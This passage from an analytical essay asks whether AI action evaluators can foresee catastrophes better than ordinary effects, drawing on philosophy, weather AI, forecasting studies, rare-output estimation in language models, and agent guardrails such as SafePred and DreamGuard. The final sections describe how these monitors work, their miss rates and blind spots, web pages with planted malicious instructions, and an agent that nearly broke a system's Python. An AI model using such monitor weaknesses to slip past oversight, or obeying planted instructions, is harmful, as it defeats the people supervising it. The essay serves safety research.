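If a predictor underestimates the probability *p* of each step in a chain by a factor of 1.2, its estimate for the whole chain is too low by a factor of 1.7 for three steps and 6.2 for ten. A sixfold underestimate won't change whether an action is vetoed unless the true risk is fairly close to the threshold. But a dangerous action won't be vetoed if the predictor leaves out the whole chain and puts the risk at zero, which is more likely when the chain is new.

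Some catastrophes are also hard to foresee because each step leading to them is harmless on its own. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) gives the example of a car that merges a little assertively. It hits nobody, but the cars behind it brake one after another, which can create danger further back. The paper argues that predicting further into the future doesn't fully solve the problem, because the system also has to remember which earlier actions caused trouble, and why.

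*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tested whether language models can judge such steps together. Half of its 1,000 action sequences lead to something openly unethical. In one of them, a university department publishes its admission criteria, changes their weights, and discusses which applicants would suit which professors. Each step is legitimate, but together they prepare the department to choose favored candidates in advance. The model sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one and must predict where they lead.

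GPT-5.4 missed 31 percent of the unethical sequences but raised no false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, was 0.815. Human annotators averaged 0.907 after the researchers removed those who scored below 0.3. A monitor that labeled every sequence unethical would score 0.667. Some small models did worse when they reasoned before answering, often because they judged each step by itself or accepted anything that looked like a formal procedure. Another model wrote the sequences, which are only 5 to 10 steps long. They mostly test whether a monitor can detect bad intentions, and a catastrophe that nobody intends may leave fewer clues.

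The last argument that catastrophes are harder to foresee concerns the time horizon. A threshold reduces the precision a forecast needs, but not the period it must cover. To say whether an action has more than a 1 in a million chance of causing a disaster within a century, a predictor has to consider a century of possible events. A shorter forecast is enough only if the predictor just has to check that the system can still return to safety, as with Ammann's backup controllers.

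### Cluelessness about ordinary effects

The philosopher James Lenman's *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) disputes the assumption, made so far in this comparison, that ordinary effects are fairly predictable. The paper argues against consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an action depends on its consequences. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"*, the argument starts from the claim that actions that affect which people come to exist usually have enormous consequences that nobody can trace. Many important actions are of this kind, and a great many trivial ones lead to such actions. The consequences we can foresee are therefore only a tiny part of the total.

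*Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) gives the example of someone who helps an old lady across the road. Helping her slightly changes when both of them meet other people, which changes those people's days too. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds is enough to change which child they conceive. Everything that child does over a lifetime then follows partly from the decision to help.

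Greaves argues that these effects don't all cancel out, because the size of the sum of many independent gains and losses tends to grow with the square root of their number. Suppose that one action is better than another by 10 points in its foreseeable effects, and that the choice also has 10,000 unforeseeable effects, each equally likely to add or subtract 1 point. The unforeseeable effects will add up to about 80 points on average, in one direction or the other, so the action that looks better will turn out worse about 46 percent of the time.

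Helping an old lady could lead to a future dictator, but not helping her could just as plausibly do so. Greaves concludes that such unforeseeable effects contribute nothing to the difference in expected value between the two actions, so decisions can be based on the foreseeable ones. If one action's foreseeable effects are 10 points better than another's, its expected value is therefore 10 points higher. An evaluator that ranks actions by expected value can leave out the unforeseeable effects, even though they may dominate what actually happens.

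This reply depends on a principle of indifference, which assigns possibilities equal probability when the evidence favors none of them. Lenman rejects the principle, and in its general form it does lead to contradictions. If someone is about to take an unknown book from a shelf, the chance that it is red is one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but much lower if they are "red", "blue", "green" and so on. Greaves answers that only some uses of the principle fail, and that medical statistics would be impossible without others. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) takes a less confident position, arguing that nobody can defend the principle independently but that practical reasoning requires it.

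Greaves thinks there is a more serious problem, which she calls *complex cluelessness*. It arises when there are real reasons to expect both good and bad long-term effects, and no clear way to weigh them. Giving people bed nets, for example, saves children from malaria but also changes the size of the population. There are serious arguments for and against that change, and they are not symmetrical. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects the distinction between simple and complex cluelessness, and concludes that even the simple cases are more troubling than Greaves believes.

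*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) gives a numerical example of such a choice. A donor can pay for bed nets, worth 10 points to a child, or grant a sick child's wish, worth 1. Future generations lose 100 points if resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. The chance that resources run out is 30 percent if the donor grants the wish, but the evidence is consistent with any figure from 30 to 80 percent if the donor pays for nets. Granting the wish therefore has an expected value of 6 points, while the expected value of paying for nets could be anywhere from −60 to 15. The evidence doesn't favor any value in that range over another, so the donor can't say which choice is better.

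Kollin and colleagues propose to set aside, or "bracket", the people for whom nobody can tell which option is better, and to decide based on everyone else. The donor would ignore future generations and pay for the nets. An evaluator could similarly score only the effects it can forecast, though its scores would no longer be estimates of an action's total value.

DiGiovanni (2026), in a summary also titled *Cluelessness*, argues that we have no reason to assume the remaining unknown effects cancel in expectation, because discovering a new possible consequence should change what we expect of the undiscovered ones. This seems right for broad attempts to improve the future, where people have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their conclusions. But DiGiovanni accepts that people can make sound comparisons in settings they understand well and have often succeeded in before.

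### Does the same doubt apply to catastrophes?

Unforeseeable effects include catastrophes, but a veto can disregard many of them if, like LawZero's design, it compares acting with not acting. One way to do this is to look at the risk that the action adds:

P(K | a) − P(K | no action)

If Greaves is right about simple cases, the possibilities of future dictators cancel out in this difference, as they do in a ranking.

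Complex cluelessness remains even for catastrophes. Kollin and colleagues accept that we may know extinction would be bad, but argue that this doesn't tell us which actions make it more likely. They cite the philosopher Simon Friederich, who pointed out in 2025 that precautions can backfire. Having fewer nuclear weapons could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely. Research on new pathogens could help prevent a pandemic or help someone start one.

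How much cluelessness matters depends on the action. A research program or an arms treaty can have several large effects, some raising risk and others lowering it, and it may be unclear even whether the overall risk goes up or down. If the proposal is to pour a toxin into a reservoir, one route to harm is so much more likely than the others that the remaining doubts hardly affect the estimate. Cluelessness is therefore a serious problem for an evaluator of broad policies, but a much smaller one for an evaluator of an agent's individual actions.

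### Four examples

Suppose an AI agent wants to order DNA that someone could use to build a dangerous virus. An evaluator would have to know whether the research will succeed and who will use it in order to forecast the ordinary benefits. It can judge the danger by comparing the sequence with those of known pathogens and checking who is buying. All the arguments that catastrophes are easier to foresee apply here: the event is broadly defined, nearly everyone wants to prevent it, obtaining the material is a recognizable step, and refusing usually does little harm. The check can still fail if the virus is new, or if the buyer splits the order among several companies so that each piece looks harmless.

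When a central bank raises its interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point, it is easier to judge whether the increase will cause a catastrophe than to predict its ordinary effects. Borrowing soon becomes more expensive, but most of the effect on prices and jobs takes a year or more, and economists disagree about its size. Central banks have made many such changes and can reverse one at their next meeting, so a single small change is very unlikely to cause lasting disaster. An evaluator that only vetoes catastrophic actions would correctly allow the increase, but it would also allow the alternatives, and the bank would still have to choose among them. This reasoning applies only to single changes in normal times. Many economists think that tight monetary policy helped turn the downturn of 1929 into the Great Depression, through bank failures and falling prices.

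Predicting the slow depletion of an aquifer takes little forecasting skill. Suppose that 1,000 wells together lower the water level by 0.3 meters a year, after accounting for rain, and that 30 meters of usable water remain. The aquifer will run dry in about a century. But one well lowers the level by only 0.3 millimeters a year, a hundred-thousandth of what remains, so an evaluator that examines each well separately will approve them all. There is also no clear point of no return, although clay layers can compact as they lose water and never hold as much again. The difficulty is in what the evaluator examines, so it needs a limit on total pumping and must count each well's share against that limit.

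Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are the best example against the claim that catastrophes are easier to foresee than ordinary effects. Chemists introduced them as refrigerants around 1930, and the benefits were obvious at once. Earlier refrigerants, such as ammonia and sulfur dioxide, were toxic, while CFCs were neither toxic nor flammable and hardly reacted with anything. The same stability lets CFCs last long enough to reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light.

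Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland identified how CFCs could destroy the ozone layer only in 1974. A year earlier, James Lovelock, who had measured CFCs over the Atlantic, had written that they posed no conceivable hazard. Anyone would have recognized the loss of the ozone layer as a disaster, but for more than forty years nobody connected it with the CFCs in refrigerators, so a veto with any reasonable threshold would not have blocked them.

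Only a very broad precautionary rule would have helped, such as a ban on releasing large amounts of any substance that doesn't break down. Such a rule would also have blocked many harmless products, and people would have gone on using toxic refrigerants in the meantime. Still, a good forecast was possible without past cases once somebody asked the right question. Molina and Rowland worked out the danger from chemistry eleven years before other scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole.

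| Example | Ordinary effects | Catastrophe | Which is easier to foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order for a dangerous pathogen | Depend on the success of the research | Requires a step that a supplier can check | Catastrophe |
| Small change in interest rates | Delayed, with disputed size | Very unlikely from one reversible change | Catastrophe |
| Depletion of an aquifer | Mostly visible within a season | Obvious in total, invisible for each well | Similar in total; ordinary effects for a single well |
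| Chlorofluorocarbons | Obvious at once | Unknown mechanism, decades of delay | Ordinary effects |

The argument that catastrophes are easier to foresee applies to those that someone can cause only through a known, detectable step, as with many deliberate attacks. It also applies to familiar actions that people can reverse before serious harm builds up. The argument that catastrophes are harder to foresee applies to harms from unknown mechanisms, as with many new technologies, and to the side effects of broad policies that could raise or lower the same risk. It applies to gradually accumulating harm only if an evaluator judges each contribution separately.

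## Evidence on forecasting rare harms and ordinary effects

We need measurements, not just the philosophical arguments, to know how well anyone forecasts rare harms or ordinary effects. The two cases require very different amounts of data.

### What rarity costs

Suppose an action has an unknown probability *p* of causing harm, and *n* independent trials have all ended without any. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

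(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 harmless trials, the risk could still be 1 percent. Showing that the risk is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials if none causes harm, or about 4.7 million if one does.

Average effects usually take far less data to estimate than rare harms. If results vary with a standard deviation of 1, the average of *n* observations has a margin of error of 1.96/√n, so about 1,500 observations are enough to estimate it to within 0.05. A randomized trial, which compares two groups, needs about 6,100 people in total for the same precision. These numbers are smaller only because an error of 0.05 is acceptable for ordinary decisions. Measuring an average to within 0.001 would take almost 4 million observations.

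Rarity also makes most alarms false. Suppose that 1 action in 100,000 is catastrophic and that a detector misses 1 percent of catastrophic actions and rejects 1 percent of harmless ones. Out of 10 million actions, 100 are catastrophic, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also rejects about 100,000 harmless actions, so only about 1 alarm in 1,000 is real. Lowering the false alarm rate would raise that share much more than lowering the miss rate would.

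| False alarm rate | False alarms in 10 million actions | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 1 in 2 |

Even the detector in the top row is useful. Only one of the 9.9 million actions it passes is catastrophic, so the risk per action falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 10 million. Whether that is worth 100,000 false alarms depends on how much is lost by reviewing or abandoning a harmless action.

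An evaluator's miss rate, the share of catastrophic actions it fails to catch, is hard to measure. By the 3/n rule, a developer who wants 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent must test the evaluator on about 300 catastrophic actions, and it must catch all of them. If 1 action in 100,000 is catastrophic, collecting 300 real cases would take about 30 million actions. Developers write artificial test cases instead, which may be easier to detect than real ones.

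### Storms missing from the training data

Weather is one of the few fields where severe events are rare but still numerous enough to count. AI weather models learn from past weather instead of solving the equations of physics, and they now beat physics-based models on most everyday measures.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested how a model performs when its training data lacks the worst events. They trained one version of the weather model FourCastNet on all the weather from 1979 to 2015. For a second version, they removed every sample in which sea-level pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (lower pressure means a stronger storm). This removed a quarter of the data and roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above. For a control version, they removed the same number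 of samples, but none with such storms. They trained each version five times and tested it on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, which they defined as a pressure below 970 hectopascals.

The full and control versions predicted most, but not all, of the strengthening. The version trained without strong storms predicted pressures that barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast began with a storm stronger than any tropical storm in the training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken. A forecaster relying on it would have expected a moderate hurricane and had no sign that the forecast was wrong.

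Ordinary tests did not reveal the problem. All three versions did about equally well on global weather and on weaker cyclones, and the version trained without strong storms even predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well as the full version. The gridworld model that failed to predict picking up a key also had an unremarkable average error.

Two further versions were trained without strong storms from just one ocean, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. They predicted Category 5 storms in that ocean much better than the version trained without strong storms from any ocean, and the version missing the Pacific storms did about as well as the full model on 3 of 13 Pacific storms. Training on storms outside the tropics, which can have equally low pressure, did not help the models predict Category 5 storms, because a different physical mechanism drives them. A model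 can therefore predict an event that is new to a region if the same mechanism has produced similar events elsewhere. The extreme rainfall in Dubai in 2024, which the AI model GraphCast predicted well, may be a real case of this, and *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines it in detail.

Sun and colleagues tested one fairly early model on one kind of weather. They expect other AI weather models to share the weakness, because those models learn in much the same way.

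### Record-breaking heat

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, studied a much larger set of events. They collected every case in 2020 in which temperature or wind at some place on land broke its record for the calendar month, including about 163,000 heat records. They compared three AI models with the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Most of the AI models were more accurate across all weather, but the physics-based model was more accurate on records at almost every lead time.

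The AI models predicted too few record-breaking events. Their errors grew almost in proportion to how far an event exceeded the old record, as if their forecasts were capped near the highest value in the training data. The models also tended to be wrong about the same events, so averaging their forecasts would probably help little.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) object in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that this comparison was unfair because these AI models were trained to predict the average of all the outcomes that might follow. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of 41 degrees and an 80 percent chance of 35, and the record is 40. The average is 36.2 degrees, so a model that predicts averages perfectly will not predict a record. Each run of a physics model produces one possible outcome, and one run in five would give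 41.

The objection probably doesn't explain the whole result. Zhang and colleagues also varied the temperature at which a forecast counted as predicting a record, which should have corrected for a uniform tendency to underpredict, and the physics model still did better. But *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) used a score that allows for such tendencies and found that two of the three AI models, GraphCast and FuXi, were more informative than the physics model in most settings, and that this changed little for record-breaking events.

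Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing *ensembles*, which are sets of forecasts that together represent the range of possible outcomes. If 10 of an ensemble's 50 forecasts exceed the record, the forecast probability of exceeding it is about 20 percent. The researchers tested two AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, on heat over land in 2022. They compared these with the physics ensemble, both raw and after the kind of statistical correction weather services use.

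| Ensemble | Records hotter than every member | Observed records divided by the number forecast, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physics, corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 0.97 |

A ratio of 1 in the last column means that records occurred as often as the forecasts implied. The raw physics ensemble predicted too few records, and the corrected version predicted too many. Both AI ensembles had ratios close to 1, and they also scored better than both physics ensembles on how well their probabilities matched what happened.

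This is strong evidence that AI predictors can give trustworthy probabilities for some events outside their historical range. But it covers only one year and one variable, and the AI models' measured advantage depends on which weather data they are scored against. Two standard reconstructions of the 2022 weather contain about 620,000 and 800,000 heat records but share only 317,000. When scored against one of them, the AI ensembles lost much of their lead and were sometimes worse than the physics ensemble. The AI models again did better when scored against readings from 5,778 weather stations, but half of the heat records at those stations were still hotter than any member of the AI ensembles predicted.

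Results for tropical cyclones are more mixed. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted location better than the physics ensemble for about 90 percent of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could compare. But FGN underestimated peak winds, which the physics ensemble predicted to within 10 percent on average. Training on records of past cyclones may fix this. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model trained partly on such records. Its forecasts of path, strength and size were on average as accurate as those that leading operational models made a day or more later.

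That model can also produce ensembles of up to 1,000 members. Larger ensembles matter for a veto because the 3/n rule also applies to simulated futures. If none of 50 members contains a catastrophe, the predictor's probability of one could still be almost 6 percent. If none of 1,000 members does, the upper bound is 0.3 percent. Lowering the bound to the drought example's threshold of 1 in 20,000 would take 60,000 members.

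### From weather to society

Weather forecasting has advantages that forecasting social consequences lacks. The same physics applies everywhere, instruments measure the whole planet, and forecasters learn within days whether they were right. When an AI weather model is weak on a type of event, a physics-based model can check it or supply extra training data. No equations of comparable accuracy describe how a company, a market or a government will respond to an action. People also react to forecasts, while the weather is unaffected by them.

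Weather records are also not very rare. Fewer than 1 in 100 temperatures in the 2022 test broke a record, while an evaluator deciding whether to veto an action may have to distinguish a risk of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in a million. Good calibration on weather records is therefore no evidence of good calibration on risks that small.

The failures probably carry over to AI evaluators better than the successes do. A predictor trained on logs of an agent's routine work is much like FourCastNet trained without strong storms. It can score well on every ordinary test and still predict something mild when a disaster is coming, and its output may give no sign of the error. Since this can happen with weather, one of the best-measured systems in the world, it can surely happen with systems that are measured less well.

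The transfer between oceans suggests that such a predictor might still foresee harms that happen in the same way as harms recorded elsewhere. Agents that wipe company databases do so in much the same way, so records from one company should help predict the harm at another. Records of earlier products would not have helped predict the damage from chlorofluorocarbons, because no earlier product had done damage in that way.

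### Predicting the results of experiments

The best tests of how well a predictor forecasts ordinary effects on people use experiments whose results it has not seen. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate participants in 70 American survey experiments. They predicted the effect of each message or other treatment by comparing the simulated answers of people who had received it with those of people who had not. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, which was at least as good as human forecasts.

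The final version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026. It reports that the correlation stayed high for studies that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended. But GPT-4 overestimated effect sizes, by a factor of about two according to the German newspaper taz. In a second set of 15 very large studies, the correlations were lower but similar to those of pooled expert forecasts.

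Such an error doesn't affect an evaluator that only ranks actions, because doubling every effect leaves the order of the actions unchanged. It matters when the evaluator must compare an effect with something else, such as the cost of sending a message. If the error is consistent, it is easy to correct by halving every forecast.

Realistic simulated answers don't guarantee correct estimates of effects, as *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) argues. Suppose people rate a policy 5 out of 10 on average, or 5.5 if they have read an argument for it. A simulator that returns 5.2 for both groups is nearly right about each, but it wrongly predicts that the argument has no effect.

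Experiments on real behavior are a harder test than surveys. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) used a language model to predict the results of 276 field experiments from well-known economics papers, with 78 percent accuracy. Predictions were often poor for experiments about ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas, which are common subjects in disputes about welfare. The model's training data may also have included some of the results, since the papers were prominent.

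*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) largely avoided this problem by using only results that came out after each model's training data ended. Most of the studies were randomized trials. The models read the researchers' published plans and forecast each effect without web access. Vivalt expressed the errors in standard deviations (SD) of the outcome, so that effects on wages and test scores could be compared. The table covers 862 forecasts about 21 papers.

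| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| No effect, every time | 0.040 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

GPT-6 Astra's median error was small, at 0.053 SD, but the effects were also small. Part of the measured error is chance variation in the trials. Where Vivalt could subtract that part, the mean squared error was 0.0145 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.0383 for predicting no effect. Taking square roots gives a typical error of 0.12 SD and a typical effect of 0.20 SD, so the error is about 60 percent of the size of the effect. A randomized trial with about 280 participants would be roughly as accurate as GPT-6 Astra.

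That accuracy is impressive for a forecast that costs almost nothing, and it is enough to distinguish a policy with a large benefit from a useless one. But an evaluator with this accuracy could not reliably choose between two programs whose effects differ by 0.05 SD unless its errors for both were similar. Forecast errors were also much larger for a few papers than for the rest, and an evaluator that scores actions in full would pass those errors on to its decisions.

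The models' uncertainty estimates were fairly accurate. Each model gave ranges that should contain the result 80 percent of the time, and for five of the six models, the ranges contained it in 75 to 83 percent of cases. Errors were generally larger when the ranges were wider, so an evaluator could use the width to decide when to ask a person or run a trial.

Vivalt notes that carefully documented studies may be the easiest to predict, and models did tend to do better on longer plans. Each question also specified the outcome to forecast, while the predictor in a factored evaluation has to identify the relevant outcomes itself. In 1930, for example, nobody would have thought to ask how a new refrigerant would affect the ozone layer. Such trials also don't test forecasts of catastrophes, since researchers don't run experiments they expect to end in one.

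### Forecasting tournaments

Tournaments cover a wider range of events, such as elections, company results and wars. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters from the forecasting site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points. The professionals still took the top four places in the individual ranking. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concludes that the best AI models are probably level on that benchmark with people who have an outstanding forecasting record.

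These results are weak evidence about forecasts of rare events, because a tournament can reward a forecaster for underestimating their probability. Suppose a tournament has 100 questions about unrelated disasters, each with a true chance of 1 in 1,000. One forecaster gives the correct probability every time, and another says 1 in 100,000. There is about a 90 percent chance that none of the disasters happens, in which case the second forecaster gets a slightly better score despite being wrong by a factor of 100. It would take thousands of such questions to show reliably which forecaster was right.

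Forecasting an event also differs from forecasting what an action would cause, as with water rationing and shortages. Tournament scores can hide the difference. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 banks, 100 are in trouble. A troubled bank has a 40 percent chance of failing if left alone and a 20 percent chance if the government rescues it, while a sound bank has a 1 percent chance. The government rescues 90 of the troubled banks and no others.

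| | Banks | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescued | 90 | 18 | 20% |
| Not rescued | 910 | 13 | 1.4% |

A tournament forecaster who knows only whether the government rescued a bank will score well by putting the chance of failure at 20 percent for a rescued bank and 1.4 percent for any other. An evaluator that used these numbers to judge a proposed rescue would conclude that rescues make failure 14 times as likely, when in fact they halve the risk. A tournament can't expose this mistake because it scores forecasts only against what happened, not against what would have happened if the government had acted differently.

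A randomized trial can show what a treatment causes because chance decides who receives it. Vivalt's results are therefore better evidence about a consequence predictor than the tournament results, though they cover a narrower range of subjects. Good forecasters may well know enough about banks to answer the causal question correctly if someone asks it. But Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), which rates AI forecasters as close to the best humans, suggests that figuring out how to use forecasts in decisions may now be harder than producing accurate ones.

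### Estimating risks too rare to observe

If a harm is too rare to show up in tests, a developer can try to estimate its probability indirectly. Researchers have developed several ways to do this for language model outputs, where the same problem arises. A model that gives a dangerous answer once in 100 million requests will probably never do so in testing, but it will do so about ten times a day if it receives a billion daily requests.

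*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) extrapolates from the largest risks that can be measured. Even if no sampled answer to a request is harmful, one can often calculate the probability that the model would produce a specific harmful answer. This probability is negligible for most requests and much higher for a few. As the number of requests grows, the highest probability among them tends to grow in a regular way described by *extreme-value theory*, the statistics of maximums.

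Suppose the riskiest of 100 test requests has a 10⁻⁸ probability of producing a certain behavior, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ probability. The exponent has halved with a tenfold increase in requests. If this pattern continues, the probability will be 10⁻² for the riskiest of 10,000 requests and 10⁻¹ for the riskiest of 100,000. A behavior that looked impossible in a small test would then probably appear soon after release.

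Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict undesirable behaviors at up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. The method assumes that the test requests resemble the ones users will send and that the pattern in the tail continues. A new group of users with different intentions would break the first assumption. Searching directly for requests that trigger the behavior avoids relying on a sample, but Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find cases too rare to matter and miss others if it covers the wrong requests.

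Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study a more exact version of the problem. They start from a precise description of the possible inputs and estimate how likely a small language model is to rank one particular token (a word or part of a word) first. Plain random sampling can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, because the estimate is almost always zero in both cases.

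They compared two alternatives to plain sampling. *Importance sampling* looks for inputs that make the output likely, samples those more often, and corrects for the oversampling. If a certain phrase occurs in one input in a million, and 2 percent of inputs with the phrase produce the output, the estimate is 0.02 × 10⁻⁶, or 2 in 100 million. *Activation extrapolation* fits a probability distribution to the model's internal scores on ordinary inputs and estimates the output's probability from the tail. Both did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. But if a second phrase also triggers the output and the search misses it, the estimate will be too low.

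A follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), estimates probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ by breaking the rare event into a series of less rare ones. If one input in ten passes the first level of a score, one in ten of those passes the second, and so on through nine levels, the overall probability is 10⁻⁹. With 1,000 samples at each level, an estimate takes 9,000 samples instead of billions. However, errors multiply from level to level, as they do along a causal chain. The score must also rise on the way to the event, so the method cannot estimate harms that arrive without warning signs.

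A developer could apply the same methods to a world model to find rare catastrophes without simulating millions of futures. This would reduce the computation needed to estimate the probability the model assigns to a catastrophe, but it would not make that probability correct. For example, when FourCastNet was trained without strong storms, the pressure fell to 970 hectopascals in a few of its thousands of forecasts, but only because the simulation had become unstable. A search for Category 5 storms in this model would have found those unstable simulations and no realistic storm.

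Sun and colleagues suggest running the search in a physics-based model instead and adding the storms it finds to the AI model's training data. This could work wherever a second, independent model can simulate the events missing from the training data, as one can for storms and perhaps for power grids or computer networks. No such model exists for most harms that depend on how people and institutions behave.

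## Tests of predictive guardrails on AI agents

Developers of AI agents rarely have an independent simulator to check a predictor against, but some still use predictors to supervise agents. A predictive guardrail predicts the consequences of an agent's next action before the agent takes it, and blocks or revises the action if the consequences look unsafe. The predictor is usually a general language model prompted for the task.

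### How SafePred works

*SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail for agents that operate a computer through its ordinary interface. In one observed case, an agent that had to get a Python project running tried to change the computer's own version of Python. The change would have solved the immediate problem but broken other software that depended on the old version. A guardrail that judges only whether an action looks harmful now would probably allow it.

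SafePred's world model is a language model. Before each action, it receives:

- a text description of what is on the screen
- the proposed action
- the user's task and the agent's current plan
- up to seven recent steps
- a list of safety policies

A language model also produces the policies in advance by extracting rules from written documents and merging duplicates. SafePred adds a general rule that every action must serve the user's task.

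The world model then makes a short-term and a long-term prediction and compares both with the policies, all in a single prompt. The short-term prediction describes what will change on the screen, such as a dialog opening. The long-term prediction describes how the action will affect the rest of the task, for instance by creating an obstacle or changing something irreversibly. The model lists the policies that the action would violate, and SafePred converts this list into a risk score.

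If the score is at or below a threshold, the action can run. Otherwise, the agent receives an explanation of the predicted harm and advice on a safer alternative. The agent then revises its plan and proposes another action, which SafePred checks the same way, up to a set number of attempts.

The score reflects how serious the predicted violations are, so a threshold of 0.7 does not mean a 70 percent chance of harm. Because one prompt covers both prediction and scoring, it can be hard to tell which caused a mistake.

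SafePred predicts an action's eventual consequences directly instead of simulating the agent's next several steps, partly because errors in a simulation would accumulate from step to step. New hazards can also appear at any point, such as a malicious instruction on a web page the agent hasn't opened yet, and a simulation of the next five steps could easily miss them. The disadvantage is that nobody can check the forecast's intermediate steps.

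### SafePred's results

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred, with Qwen3-Max as its world model, on an agent that used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The OS-Harm benchmark covers office programs, email and system settings, and WASP uses web pages that contain malicious instructions. HarmonyGuard, the main comparison, judges actions without predicting their later effects.

| Guardrail | OS-Harm: followed policies | OS-Harm: completed | WASP: followed policies | WASP: completed |
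|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

The agent was safer with SafePred and also completed more tasks, probably because the guardrail's advice kept it from following planted instructions or repeating useless steps. SafePred nearly doubled the number of tokens per task and roughly tripled the running time.

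However, the tests provide little evidence about delayed harm, which is the main reason to predict consequences. The researchers classed 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as carrying a long-term risk, such as storing a password in plain text. The agent followed the policies in 41 of these tasks without a guardrail and in all 44 with SafePred. It also followed them in all 44 when its prompt included a general safety instruction, but it then completed only one of the tasks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks focus on immediate violations and seldom include delayed or cumulative harm.

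### A cheaper learned model

Running a large language model as a predictor before every action is slow and takes a lot of compute. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small neural network instead. A frozen language model converts each observation and action into numbers, and the network keeps a fixed-size summary of the run so far. Given a proposed action, the network predicts the next summary and uses it to estimate whether the action itself is hazardous and whether the run is heading toward a hazard, with a separate score for each.

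The researchers trained the second score with a target of 1 for the step just before a hazard, 0.51 for the step before that, and 0.26 for the one before that. DreamGuard averages this score over recent steps, so several weak warnings in a row can trigger an intervention.

DreamGuard sets its thresholds from safe runs. If a developer accepts false alarms in 10 percent of safe runs, the threshold is set so that about one safe run in ten has at least one score above it. This controls the false alarm rate for similar runs, but it doesn't limit the miss rate. DreamGuard also lacks part of the appeal of factored evaluation, because its predicted summary is a list of numbers that a separate scorer can't read.

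A DreamGuard check takes 25 milliseconds on average, compared with between 7 and 19 seconds for SafePred in the same tests. It also caught many more unsafe runs:

| Benchmark | DreamGuard: unsafe runs caught | DreamGuard: false alarms | SafePred: unsafe runs caught | SafePred: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 37.0% | 44.4% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 33.5% | 5.1% |
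| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 37.5% | 1.2% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 14.7% | 30.8% |

The researchers trained DreamGuard on SafetyDrift, a benchmark where harm builds up over several steps, but tested it on separate runs. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs. If DreamGuard missed one of 27 unsafe runs, its true miss rate could still be about 16 percent. On the other three benchmarks, which mostly test immediate hazards, it missed about a quarter of unsafe runs.

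SafePred raised alarms on SafetyDrift more often in safe runs than in unsafe ones. It may have been at a disadvantage, both because it relies on written policies and descriptions of a computer screen and because the developers of a competing system ran the test. Still, it did so much worse than in its original results that developers shouldn't assume a guardrail that does well on one benchmark will do well on another.

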